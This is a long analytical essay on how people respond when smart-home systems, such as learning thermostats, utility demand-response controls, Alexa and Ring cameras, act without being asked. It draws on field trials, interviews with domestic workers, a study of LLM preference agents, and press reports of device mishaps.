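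They also disagreed about hot water. Brandon capped the heater at 42°C to avoid waste, Ashley raised it to 50°C in winter, and he turned it down again. Sometimes she found out only after undressing. She eventually stopped arguing and now adjusts the temperature herself before each shower. A learning water heater would record their conflicting habits and might settle on 46°C, which neither of them wants.

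Overrides can surprise people too. A grandmother in a third family did not speak English and was used to physical switches, so she turned the air conditioning off by hand. It did not start at its next scheduled time, and the family noticed only when the room was hot. Hong and colleagues conclude that automation rearranges the work of keeping a family comfortable without removing it. The families they studied had children aged 7 to 12 and already owned smart appliances, some of which could not connect to other devices. A couple living alone may have less to negotiate.

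Earlier researchers had noticed similar divisions. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) describes a 2012 study by Mennicken and Huang that distinguished the people who drive the adoption of home technology, the people responsible for it and "passive users". Other researchers divide users into pilots, who install the system and choose its settings, and passengers, who live with the result. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) gives the example of flatmates who control the temperature through an app that the others don't use. In social housing, the pilot may be a landlord who lives elsewhere, as one of Nilsson and colleagues' participants pointed out.

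If the heating sends its approval prompts only to the pilot's phone, they protect only the pilot's control. Flatmates without the app would still find the room getting colder with no explanation, and would have to take it up with the pilot. In the worst cases, the pilot is abusive. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes work by McKay and Miller on abusers who use smart devices to control the temperature, hot water and lighting to exert power over someone else. Requiring the account holder's approval would not protect the victim in such a home, because the devices are already following the account holder's commands.

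### Working in someone else's smart home

Domestic workers are bystanders whose income depends on the account holder. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 of them in Britain, which lasted 74 minutes on average. All 18 regularly used or encountered AI-driven devices in their employers' homes and in their own.

One nanny was holding a crying baby when a camera with motion and crying detection turned to face her, though no one in the room had told it to. The camera may have been working as intended, and a parent at the office may have found the feature reassuring, but the nanny found it intrusive and felt she had almost no personal space. Several workers feared that employers would use the alerts to judge them, for example by checking how quickly they had responded to a cry. A mistaken inference about a worker could cost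 her a job, which is a more serious harm than a thermostat making a room cold.

Some of the devices also kept information about people who had left. The same nanny found a previous worker's name still in an employer's smart speaker and wondered what it would keep about her. She had not chosen the speaker and could not inspect or delete its records.

Many workers also saw advantages in cameras, which could support their account in a dispute with a child or show that they had done their work. A worker in a house with more than 20 cameras felt entirely secure. Workers objected mainly to secrecy, cameras in bedrooms, and employers sharing footage. One employer moved a camera from a bedroom to the living room when a worker asked, but others refused similar requests. Another worker would stand with her back to the camera to send a text.

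These workers had more control at home, where they could disable features they disliked but that stayed on at work. Some turned off motion detection, facial recognition or cloud backup after seeing how employers used them. One avoided speakers that listen all the time, or kept them out of her bedroom. This is some of the clearest interview evidence that unease affects use, but it relies on workers' own accounts, as He and colleagues did not inspect any devices or interview employers. The devices in workers' own homes also usually had fewer AI features to turn off.

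People with even less bargaining power may stop objecting. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) compared 30 interviews from Jordan in 2022 with 28 from 2025, after the country had passed a data protection law. Sixteen people took part both times. In 2022, householders mostly justified cameras as a matter of safety. By 2025, some argued they were entitled to use them because the law did not forbid it.

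Domestic workers objected less openly than before. One said nobody had asked her and "the camera was just there". Migrant domestic workers in Jordan cannot change employers, resign or leave the country without their employer's written approval, and an activist described their apparent acceptance as a way of surviving. Albayaydh and colleagues interviewed only seven workers in 2025 and warn against applying their findings to other populations. Britain has different laws, but a live-in nanny whose visa depends on her job may have similar reasons to keep quiet.

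In *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on Amazon's Alexa, Google's Nest or Microsoft's Azure IoT, a platform for connected devices. These practitioners said the same behaviour could seem caring in one home and intrusive in another. They treated hesitation, long silences and disengagement as signs of discomfort.

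Those signs are ambiguous, since a customer may stop using a feature because it is useless rather than unsettling. They also come mainly from people who are free to stop. If a nanny turns her back on a camera that her employer likes, the camera stays on, and the company will probably count the household as satisfied in its usage figures.

### An agent that has to earn its freedom

Michael Fell, who led the 2015 experiment on British electricity tariffs, has since studied how people might work with an AI agent on their household energy. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 British adults helped to build agents that would represent their views. A language model first wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an online interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, answered questions about energy, and compared their answers with the agent's.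 If the answers differed too much, the software revised the description and the agent tried again. The agents only answered questions and had no control over anyone's heating.

At first, all participants preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. They liked the idea of help with a subject they had little time for, and one would have been happy for AI to find the best tariff. But they distrusted agents supplied by companies with something to gain, such as energy suppliers, much as Nilsson and colleagues' participants had been suspicious of washing machine makers. One man said he opposed automated control of appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he decided that his objection was to outsiders having control, and that he would rather manage his own energy use with smart controls.

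Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their finished agent represented their preferences well. Fell then put new scenarios to each person and agent separately, and their agreement on which side to take ranged from complete to almost none. In one scenario, electric cars would charge more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews had not covered cars. The agents never gave a neutral answer, and they resembled one another more than the people did.

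Fell suggests that taking part itself encouraged participants to trust the agent too much, and calls the process an "overtrust engine". They had seen only a few tests, which usually ended well because the software kept revising the description. Seeing their own details in it may have made fairly general statements seem personal. They may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to make it. Some changed their opinions to match the agent's, so agreement rose without the agent improving.

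Fell had no comparison group that received a ready-made agent, so the study does not prove that participation caused the trust. People's views on unfamiliar energy questions also change from day to day, so their later answers are not a fixed standard for judging the agents. All the agents ran on the same model, and each represented one person rather than a household.

If Fell is right, the common proposal that a home system should begin by asking and act alone once it has earned trust has a weakness. A father might approve every heating suggestion for a month and then turn the prompts off. His approvals would cover only the situations that arose that month. One of Fell's participants worried about a sick child who could not get warm, and that situation might not arise in a mild October. The system would also have a record of only the father's approvals, with no input from a grandmother living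 upstairs.

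## Homes where lights and heating changed on their own

The agents in Fell's study controlled nothing, so disagreeing with them did not affect how warm participants were. When a real heating system changes to the wrong setting, the resident can change it back. These overrides are evidence of what people do rather than what they tell pollsters, but the reason is not clear from the override alone. A resident who turns the heating back up at nine in the evening may simply be cold, or may resent that it changed at all. Few field trials were designed to distinguish these reasons, but several include details that help.

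### A charge for every correction

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, fitted his own house with more than 75 sensors and with software to control the lights, air and water heating, and ventilation. The home-automation industry had been promising such houses for 25 years, and Mozer thought few people had one partly because someone had to tailor the software to each household. He wanted his house to program itself based on how people lived in it.

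He called the system ACHE, for adaptive control of home environments. It had two conflicting aims: to provide the light, warmth and hot water people wanted before they asked, and to use little energy. ACHE added the cost of electricity and gas to a penalty for discomfort, then looked for the settings with the lowest total. Whenever someone adjusted a light or the thermostat by hand, the software treated this as a failure of its own setting and increased the penalty. It would therefore keep a lamp dim if nobody touched it, but soon switch to a brighter setting if somebody turned the lamp up every evening.

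Heating was harder than lighting, because a house warms slowly and the furnace has to start before anyone feels cold. The heating controller described in *The Neurothermostat* used a neural network combined with a look-up table to predict when people would be at home. It also predicted how quickly the house would respond to the furnace, then searched for the best sequence of on/off decisions for the furnace.

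In a simplified example, warming the house in advance costs 50p and the software counts a cold homecoming as a £2 loss. Heating early is then worthwhile if the chance that somebody will be home is above one in four (0.5 ÷ 2). If the loss is set at £1, the chance has to be above one in two.

Like Horvitz's rule, this sum includes no separate penalty for acting without being asked. If a resident turned a lamp up because they were annoyed that the software had adjusted it, the software would treat this only as a sign that the lamp had been too dim.

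Mozer lived with the system for several months. According to *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), he concluded that an adaptive home has to teach its occupants how it works, so that they can respond sensibly when some or all of it fails. He thought this even though he had designed the system and knew far more about it than a guest would. But a designer is also the person least likely to feel that the software has taken a decision away from him, so his experience is a poor guide to whether other occupants would resent it.

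People who had bought home automation, rather than invented it, had more ordinary complaints. For *Home Automation in the Wild* (2011), Brush, Lee and colleagues visited 14 households with long experience of it, good and bad. They identified four barriers to wider use: high cost of ownership, inflexibility, poor manageability and difficulty securing the system. They did not list automation acting unprompted as a barrier. That may be partly because these households had chosen automation and lived with it, so the study was unlikely to include people who could not bear it. Inflexibility and poor manageability can also feel like a loss of control to someone who cannot make the lights do anything else. Still, these two barriers are close to what Edwards and Grinter had predicted ten years earlier, and both can occur in a system that makes no decisions of its own.

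### Teaching a thermostat by accident

The Nest thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the country to automate temperature changes by learning from its users. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to turn the temperatures people chose into a schedule, and then kept revising it. Its Auto-Away feature switched the house to an energy-saving temperature after about two hours without movement near the device.

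Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households with a Nest thermostat between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a three-week diary of when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Most of those interviewed liked the device overall, especially the display and the phone app. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of those nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures, but eight said its learning did not work well.

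A software designer in California was happy with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then treated the lower temperature as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. Besides the wrong temperature, he disliked having no way to teach the device different assumptions and not knowing what it was doing.

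His case shows a problem particular to automation that learns from its users. Turning the dial on an ordinary thermostat simply gives a person back control. The Nest also used the adjustment to set future schedules, so an override meant for one evening could cause several more unwanted changes, each of which needed another override. Residents had no convenient way to mark a change as temporary. Yang and Newman suggest *exception flagging*, in which the system learns from ordinary adjustments but lets people label the ones it should ignore. They admit that people may not know at the time that a change is an exception.

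Another participant, an interaction designer in Michigan, called the thermostat "arrogant" because it would not stay at 75°F (24°C) overnight. But the same person described Auto-Away as a favourite feature, and was annoyed when it stopped working during the hottest week of the summer and left the air conditioning on in an empty house. One resident can therefore want a thermostat to follow a recent instruction and still act on its own when nobody is home.

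A software developer who lived alone in Arizona was working at home when his thermostat's Auto-Away feature wrongly registered the house as empty. By the time he checked, it was about 80°F (27°C). He set it back to 73°F (23°C) and disabled the feature. For the next six hours, he still walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it had detected him. A week later he regretted disabling Auto-Away, because the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he did not turn it back on. He wanted the feature but did not trust it to work. In an adoption survey, he would have appeared to reject unprompted action, although his objection was to a bad motion sensor.

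The clearest evidence that it matters who makes the decision comes from a web designer in Michigan. He saw in the app that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the temperature by one degree, and it then ran for six or seven. He did not mind being less comfortable because, he said, it was his "conscious decision". The comparison with the developer in Arizona is not fair, because one degree is much easier to bear than seven, but it is at least consistent with reactance theory.

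### Working around the software

Few people simply accepted the thermostat's changes or gave up on it. Others opened the app and deleted what it had added to the schedule, sometimes after finding the schedule full of small adjustments no human would have bothered to make. Some also began to control what the device learned. A software developer in Minnesota erased the whole schedule after a week of playing with the dial, then limited himself to three temperature changes a day. A professor in Colorado wrote his own schedule because he didn't want the thermostat to learn from the rest of his family, who he thought set the temperature unnecessarily high or low.

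On a usage chart, the professor's solution would look like caution about AI, but he was overriding his relatives as much as the software. His solution also took away whatever influence a learning thermostat might have given the other people in his house.

These workarounds often failed because people did not understand what they were correcting. After nine months, the developer in Minnesota found that his Nest had stopped learning. He suspected, but couldn't be sure, that he had caused this by deleting unwanted settings. An optometrist in Texas thought he had trained his thermostat never to switch to Auto-Away by telling it so often that he was at home. Months later he decided that it was just badly placed to detect movement. The Nest had little of what Bellotti and Edwards had called intelligibility.

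Only one of the 19 households had abandoned its Nest by the end of the study. Yang and Newman were struck by people's reluctance to give up the learning features, even when they complained about them. But 18 of the 19 main users were men, and most participants were technically skilled, fairly affluent and keen on new devices. Eight of the ten diary-keepers had owned the thermostat for less than three weeks when they began, so the diaries cover the period when people were most likely to be playing with it. Other members of the household often used the Nest just as they had the old thermostat.

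*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), a follow-up comparing the Nest with conventional thermostats, found that people interacted with the Nest less over time and missed chances to save energy. Fewer overrides after a year could therefore mean that the thermostat has learned what the household likes, or that the household has stopped paying attention to it.

### Three controls for one boiler

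Yang and Newman could not say whether a thermostat that did less on its own would have bothered the same people less, because everyone had the same product. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, compared three designs in British homes in February and March 2015. They posted about 3,000 letters around a city and took the first 30 suitable households to reply, so the study included only people willing to let researchers connect a computer to their boiler.

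The trial imitated an electricity market in which the price changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p a unit. Each household had a budget of £100. The researchers subtracted the cost of running the boiler, and the household kept whatever was left after four weeks. Households therefore lost money if they left the heating alone when prices were high.

In the manual design, a form of configured automation, residents set sliders to say how warm the house should be at each price level, and the thermostat followed them. In the other two designs, whenever a resident chose a temperature, the software recorded the price at that moment and revised its estimate of what that household would pay for warmth. With *direct learning*, the thermostat applied the revised estimate immediately. Because it treated each choice as only a rough guide, a resident sometimes had to press the button several times to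 move the target by half a degree. With *indirect learning*, the thermostat kept the chosen temperature for an hour, then returned to the one it had calculated.

All three had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the software learned. This gave residents a limited way to flag exceptions, which the Nest owners lacked.

| Average per household over four weeks | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
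|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the main page | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Temperature changes on the settings page | none | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Changes to the on-off schedule | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| Uses of the boost button | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spent from the £100 budget | £55 | £55 | £30 |

In total, each household made about 72 changes with the manual design, 75 with direct learning and 57 with indirect learning, or two to three a day in each case. People with direct learning adjusted the temperature less often but edited the schedule more. None of the differences was statistically significant. With ten households per design and wide variation within each group, the trial could have missed a real difference, but it offers no sign that people resisted the learning thermostats more than the manual one, which only followed their sliders.

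Alan and colleagues interviewed members of 26 households afterwards. All said they were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices for them, and most felt in control. One man was content to let it take over "as long as it's very straightforward for me to override". Without it, they would have had to check 48 prices a day, and as in Fell's tariff experiment, people were glad to avoid that work.

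Only two people complained about the temperatures the learning thermostats chose. An antiques dealer sometimes came home to a house that was much too warm, because the price was low and the software had inferred that she liked heat at that price. A teacher didn't want her house so warm at night, and the software used only the price. Both had a design that learned directly, and both complaints were about a bad guess. But the teacher also wanted the thermostat "to let me decide more and not decide for me all the time". Taking the time of day into account would have addressed her first complaint, but not necessarily her second.

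Another teacher, who had the manual design, found her house freezing and assumed the system had broken. The price had reached 35p, and the system had applied the low temperature she had set for that price on her slider, so she changed the setting. For a moment she was in the same position as someone whose software had acted unprompted, but her reaction cannot have come from dislike of a machine making decisions, because the system had only followed her settings.

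Some interviewees thought the software was memorising the times of day when they wanted heat, as a Nest would, but it was relating temperature to price. This mistake was more common with indirect learning, which was designed to hide the algorithm. Two doctoral students in computer science who had that version made the mistake, while the antiques dealer, who had direct learning, explained the software accurately. Simplifying a system by hiding how it works may therefore make it harder for residents to correct, although so few people took part that the pattern could be chance.

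In two earlier trials, Alan and colleagues had let people adjust how much the software did on its own. Their "Tariff Agent" chose a household's electricity tariff each day, and users could switch at any time between choosing it themselves, leaving it to the agent, and something in between. Ten people used it for 12 days and were willing to delegate some decisions but wanted to stay in charge. In a six-week follow-up with 12 people, users accepted responsibility for bad outcomes when they could change the agent's autonomy. In both trials, the software could at worst cost users money. The thermostat in the 2016 trial could also make them cold, yet their attitudes were still mostly favourable.

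### Overriding your own schedule

Small trials can explain why people override automatic settings but cannot show how common overrides are. The best evidence on that comes from California. For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,385 households at shopping malls, markets and festivals between July 2012 and February 2013. They offered about half, chosen at random, a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, while the rest kept their existing thermostats. The researchers tracked both groups' energy use for up to 18 months.

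Engineers' models predicted that the thermostats would cut total electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4.0%. Measured electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The thermostats did no better on hot days, at particular hours or during high-demand alerts.

To find out why, Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million records of how the heating and cooling systems in 372 of the homes had run, up to January 2013. On average, the schedules residents programmed were in line with the US government's advice on saving energy. But residents overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy.

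These residents were overriding schedules they had entered themselves. The Honeywell thermostat's main automatic decision was when to start heating or cooling to reach the next scheduled temperature on time. It also showed how a household's settings compared with its neighbours', and it displayed a prompt to make a temporary change permanent, but only if the new setting was more economical. A few residents may have found this irritating, but it is hard to see 1.7 overrides a day as a protest against unprompted action. Someone who chose 19°C in October might simply find it too cold in December.

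A maker who wants to measure unease by counting overrides needs a baseline. If people override a thermostat nearly twice a day when it follows their instructions exactly, the same number of overrides on one that adjusts itself would be no evidence of resentment. Only additional overrides could be evidence of it, and no trial has measured them by installing both kinds of thermostat in large random samples.

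The evidence that overrides caused the savings to vanish is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Brandon and colleagues found that households with efficient schedules and efficient overrides saved about as much as the engineers had predicted. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people who program efficient schedules probably differ from others in many ways. The logs cover only the treated homes, so nobody knows how often the comparison group adjusted their old thermostats. The engineers' assumptions were also generous. One manufacturer claimed savings of up to 23% compared with a house kept at a constant temperature, but many people already turned their thermostats down at night.

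Of the 689 households that had agreed to take part and were offered a thermostat, 19% turned it down, and compatibility or other problems prevented installation in another 8%. Inconvenience might explain the refusals, as might second thoughts about letting a company connect the heating to the internet, but price cannot, because the thermostat was free.

Other trials found savings. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, an account of a Nest pilot in Washington State between 2013 and 2015, reports significant savings in the average home but wide variation between homes. It also reports that some people lowered their temperature settings after installation while others raised them. Unlike the Honeywell model, the Nest rewrites the schedule itself, which could matter. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that gradually shifts a household's temperatures over several weeks until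 the schedule uses 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Customers could change the schedule back at any time.

Residents might never notice a thermostat changing its settings gradually over weeks. The change gives them no single moment at which to object, so reactance theory predicts little resistance. A low number of overrides would then be as much a sign that residents hadn't noticed the change as that they were content with it. Nest Labs sold the thermostat, so it had an incentive to treat few overrides as evidence of contentment in its paper.

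### When the electricity company turns the dial

Some households let an outsider adjust their thermostat when electricity is scarce or expensive. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent trial of this kind. The company Olivine, where three of the researchers work, remotely adjusted 75 thermostats in 63 Californian homes between February 2023 and July 2025. In 54 summer events, it let houses get up to 4°F (about 2°C) warmer than the resident had chosen, usually for two or three hours in the late afternoon or evening. Olivine emailed residents a week before each round of tests, the thermostat makers' apps displayed a message during events, and residents could override the change at any time.

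The trial helps to separate dislike of the company's remote control from dislike of the resulting temperature. On some days in the summers of 2024 and 2025, the software cooled the house two or three degrees Fahrenheit more than usual before letting it warm up. On other days it skipped this precooling. Electricity companies often assume that precooling keeps people comfortable and makes them less likely to opt out. Bourg and colleagues found slightly more opt-outs on precooling days, nearly all of them after the house had begun to warm. In interviews, people said they were more sensitive to the heat on those days, and one described an unusually large temperature swing. The company acted remotely on both kinds of day, with the same final target, so the extra opt-outs probably came from how the house felt. But the difference was small, and precooling also adds a second change for people to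 notice.

In spring 2025, Olivine sent thermostats a new instruction every hour so that the temperature would follow the price more closely. The changes were no larger than before, but residents could receive up to seven notifications in one event. No thermostat completed all of its instructions on any test day. Bourg and colleagues blame notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction with the scheme. Weather is another possible cause, since this brand of thermostat rejected instructions when it was not set to cooling, and many people may not have needed air conditioning in May. Completing seven instructions is also harder than completing one. If the researchers are right, notifying residents of every change can provoke the overrides that the notifications were supposed to prevent.

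People who opted out tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond where it had been before the event. Brehm's theory predicts this sort of overshoot, but a hot person who wants the house to cool quickly would do the same without any resentment.

Many of the thermostats that never responded belonged to people who had no objections. They turned the air conditioning on when they were hot and off when they were not, and there was nothing to adjust when it was off. One brand also had a "hold" setting that kept a temperature permanently and blocked remote changes. Interviewees given this brand for the trial had not noticed the messages about events.

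Bourg and colleagues also cite an earlier study of such programmes in California in 2019, which found an opt-out rate of 14.8%. That is the closest there is to a standard figure for how often people reject a change someone else makes to their thermostat, but the companies that run these schemes routinely remove customers who opt out too often, which lowers the rates they report. The records can also overstate how often people opt out. In Olivine's data, an event counts as an opt-out if another smart-home system changes the temperature, so an automated bedtime routine may have caused some of the recorded opt-outs.

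| Setting | Whose choice people were overriding | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Brandon and colleagues, California, 2012–13 | Their own schedule | Nearly 1.7 times a day |
| Alan and colleagues, manual design, UK, 2015 | Their own sliders | 0.6 boosts a day |
| Alan and colleagues, indirect learning | Software that learned from them | 0.5 boosts a day |
| Alan and colleagues, direct learning | Software that learned from them | 0.3 boosts a day |
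| Remote-control programmes, California, 2019 | An electricity company | 14.8% opt-out rate |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Boosts record only requests for more heat, and some were not objections. One participant in Alan and colleagues' study pressed the button with delight whenever the price fell to 5p. But nothing in the table suggests that people reverse a machine's choices more often than their own.

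### Two hot afternoons

Remote control of thermostats became a public controversy when people noticed changes they did not remember agreeing to. In June 2021, when the Texas grid operator asked the public to save power during a hot spell, some residents around Houston found their houses warmer than they had set them. They had joined Smart Savers Texas, a programme run by EnergyHub, which entered them in a prize draw in return for permission to raise their thermostats when demand was high. One man told the Houston television station KHOU that his family had woken from a nap, sweating, to find the house at 78°F (26°C). He left the programme. EnergyHub replied that participants had agreed to the terms, that the increase was at most four degrees Fahrenheit, and that anyone could opt out of an adjustment.

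The override existed, but people can't use it while they are asleep. The family had also agreed to a type of change, perhaps months earlier, but not to the specific change made that afternoon, much like the father with his September heating rule.

At the end of August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado could not change their thermostats for several hours after the electricity company Xcel Energy declared an energy emergency. They had voluntarily joined a programme that let the company adjust their thermostats in exchange for bill credits, and they could normally override its adjustments. Some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). *Smart Thermostats Are Looking Like Dumb Policy*, a critical article from the Independence Institute, a free-market group in Denver, describes people as locked out of their own thermostats and reports the defence that the event was an anomaly.

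People were angry that afternoon about both the heat in their homes and the locked thermostats, so we cannot tell from this episode which bothered them more. Some people opted out of milder events that allowed an override, like those in Olivine's trial, but there was no comparable outcry. This is consistent with the idea that people object most when a change is unpleasant and they cannot reverse it, though an emergency on a very hot day also raises temperatures more than a routine test does.

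People could not override the locked thermostats, so a count of overrides would have been zero, which could be mistaken for full acceptance. Their only way to object was to leave the programme and give up the credits. Olivine could have blocked overrides on one of the two thermostat brands in its trial, but it left that function off.

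## Products that acted or connected without being asked

Residents in the field trials had volunteered, so they knew that somebody else might change their heating. People who buy a speaker or a television have usually agreed only to a set of terms, and some find out what those terms allow when the product does something unexpected. The evidence for these episodes consists of complaints, news reports and the company's reply, which can show that something happened and how, but not how often.

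People's complaints depend on what went wrong. In a *malfunction*, the product does something its makers did not intend. In a *wrong inference*, the software runs as designed but misreads what somebody said or wanted. An *imposed default* is a feature that the company deliberately switched on without the customer requesting it.

### Strange noises

In mid-2026, some people who asked Alexa to count aloud heard guttural, breathing-like sounds between the numbers. The assistant then skipped or repeated numbers until the count no longer made sense. Amazon later explained the problem to Android Authority and said it had a fix.

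A few weeks later, Alexa users began to report that the assistant had repeated the syllable "la" for several minutes. McNeal (2026) described the reports on 5 October in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*. WinFuture's *Lalala* (2026) reported the next day that Amazon had confirmed the fault, which affected some Alexa+ users.

Neither fault changed a light, spent money or sent information anywhere, but people still found the noises creepy, probably in large part because of the voice. A flickering lamp is annoying, but it does not sound like a person behaving oddly. The owners had agreed to a talking speaker and wanted it to work. An approval prompt would not have helped, because Amazon had not intended Alexa to growl. An update that stops the noise resolves the complaint, apart from any lingering doubt about what else the speaker might do.

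### Misheard words

In March 2018, Echo owners reported that Alexa was laughing at them. NPR (2018) quoted a Reddit user who was trying to turn off some lights that kept coming back on and, after the third request, heard "an evil laugh". Amazon said that in rare cases the software mistook other speech for the command "Alexa, laugh".

Amazon disabled that phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which Alexa is less likely to mishear in other speech. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. BNN (2018) reported that Amazon sent out the update the same day it confirmed the problem. The added sentence does not prevent errors, but it lets anyone in the room know that the speaker has detected a request, which is a small gain in intelligibility in Bellotti and Edwards's sense.

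Some owners said their speakers had laughed when nobody had spoken, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) pointed out that Amazon's account did not explain these cases. One owner told Fortune (2018) that the sound was not Alexa's usual laugh. The speakers may have responded to a word from the television that the owners missed, or there may also have been a malfunction, and owners would find it hard to tell which.

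Two months later, a woman in Portland, Oregon, whom the press called Danielle, learned that her Echo had misheard her family's conversation at home, recorded it and sent the file to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. The employee called and told them to unplug their devices, according to Pullen's *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her* (2018). The family had been discussing hardwood floors, ABC13's *Amazon* (2018) reported.

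Amazon confirmed the event and gave its own account, which WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* reproduces. It involved four errors in a row:

1. A word in the background sounded like "Alexa", so the speaker began to listen.
2. The software took part of the conversation for a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud who the message was for, and the software matched something the family said to a name in the contact list.
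4. Alexa asked aloud whether that name was right, and the software took another stray word for "right".

Edwards and Grinter had worried about this kind of chain of inferences in 2001. The Echo asked before acting, which most people tell pollsters they want. It asked twice, but the family did not notice the questions, and the software interpreted their conversation as an answer.

Horvitz's rule for when software should ask assumes that the software interprets the reply correctly. If it instead registers a false "yes" with probability *e*, each question adds an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*ec*, where *p* is the chance that the person wants the action and *c* is the harm if they do not. In the earlier example of unlocking a door, *c* was 50 and the annoyance of being asked was 0.2, so mishearing one answer in 50 would add as much as 1 per question, five times the annoyance. A spoken prompt is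 therefore a poor safeguard for the actions that most need one. A tap on a phone is much harder to produce by accident.

Amazon called the string of events unlikely and said it was evaluating ways to make it even less likely, according to Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts*. An unlikely error can still happen regularly if enough speakers are listening. If each of the four misreadings had an independent one in 100 chance, for example, the whole chain would occur once in 100 million conversations. EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Sidewalk network shares home Wi-Fi with strangers, triggers privacy concerns* put the number of Echo speakers in American homes in 2021 at 58.3 million. If there were one background conversation a day near each speaker, somebody would receive an accidental recording about every other day. The true odds are presumably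 much lower, or such stories would be common.

Danielle said she felt invaded. "I'm never plugging that device in again, because I can't trust it," she told a local television station. Unlike the owners of the growling speakers, she did not want a repair. The device had acted on an inference that exposed her family's private conversation to someone they knew, and she could not tell whether its next inference would be better.

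In October 2025 an Amazon engineer testing unreleased features of Alexa+ asked it to turn off a light. It switched off the whole power strip, which also powered an aquarium filter, and the fish died. Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'* took the story from an internal channel for testers, where another employee described a speaker that started playing music at three in the morning and didn't stop until he unplugged it. Amazon replied that this version differed from the public one and that the great majority of customer feedback was positive. The engineer had given a command, so the shutdown was not unprompted, but the software applied the command to more than the light.

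### One feature that Amazon left off

*Alexa Can Now Adjust Your Smart Home Devices Without Needing to Ask* (2021) reported that Amazon released the automatic version of Hunches to customers in January 2021. This comes closer than any other episode to what people say they would never accept, since the software changes the home on a guess, without anyone approving each change. Yet Tom's Guide's *Alexa now acts on 'Hunches' to adjust your smart home* described it as "hardly a rise-of-the-robots situation". Owners had to opt in, and the article's only warning was that Amazon should let them keep this level of control as it added devices.

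The calm reception suggests that people object much less when they can opt in, but it may also mean that few people turned the feature on. Press coverage cannot show how much each explanation contributed.

### A share of the internet connection

Amazon took the opposite approach with Sidewalk, a wireless network that it switched on in the United States on 8 June 2021. Certain Echo speakers and Ring cameras became "bridges", which share a small part of their owner's internet bandwidth with other people's devices nearby. A neighbour's tracking tag or outdoor lamp could then stay connected beyond the range of the neighbour's own Wi-Fi. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon devices to share WiFi automatically unless users opt out* (2021) covered the plan on 31 May.

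Amazon automatically enrolled eligible speakers and cameras in its Sidewalk network. Snopes' *Is Amazon Sidewalk Going To Share Wi-Fi with Neighbors Without Permission?* explained that owners could opt out at any time in the Alexa app's settings. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected to how little notice owners got. "They gave us seven days to opt out," he said, according to Malwarebytes' *Amazon Sidewalk starts sharing your WiFi tomorrow, thanks*. The seven days were the time left before the default took effect, not a deadline for opting out. Others raised security concerns because the network relied on a new and little-tested wireless protocol.

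Amazon had a practical reason to turn Sidewalk on by default. The network is useful only if there are bridges nearly everywhere, and few people would go into a settings menu to help a stranger find lost keys. Hunches works for one household at a time, so Amazon could wait for each owner to switch it on. Waiting with Sidewalk might have left Amazon without a network. This reasoning also means that Amazon expected many owners not to turn Sidewalk on themselves.

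Consent can also come from the wrong person. In July 2026 LG moved to ban television apps that use the household's internet connection as a *residential proxy*, which lets paying strangers send their web traffic through it. Trevor Sutter of the security firm Spur argued that a single consent prompt buried in a TV app was not enough, particularly when a child might accept it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

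### Cameras that look for dogs

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, advertised a feature called Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026. When someone reports a lost dog in the Ring app, software searches footage from nearby outdoor cameras for a match. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner sees the dog's picture beside the footage and decides whether to share the clip, according to the company's description in PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026).

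Ring included an approval prompt, but it came after the search. The search was on by default, and Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* explained how to turn it off. Even careful writers struggled to describe what owners had agreed to. *The “Search Party” Backfire*, an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, refers to "opted-in" cameras, then explains in the next sentence that Ring enrols owners automatically.

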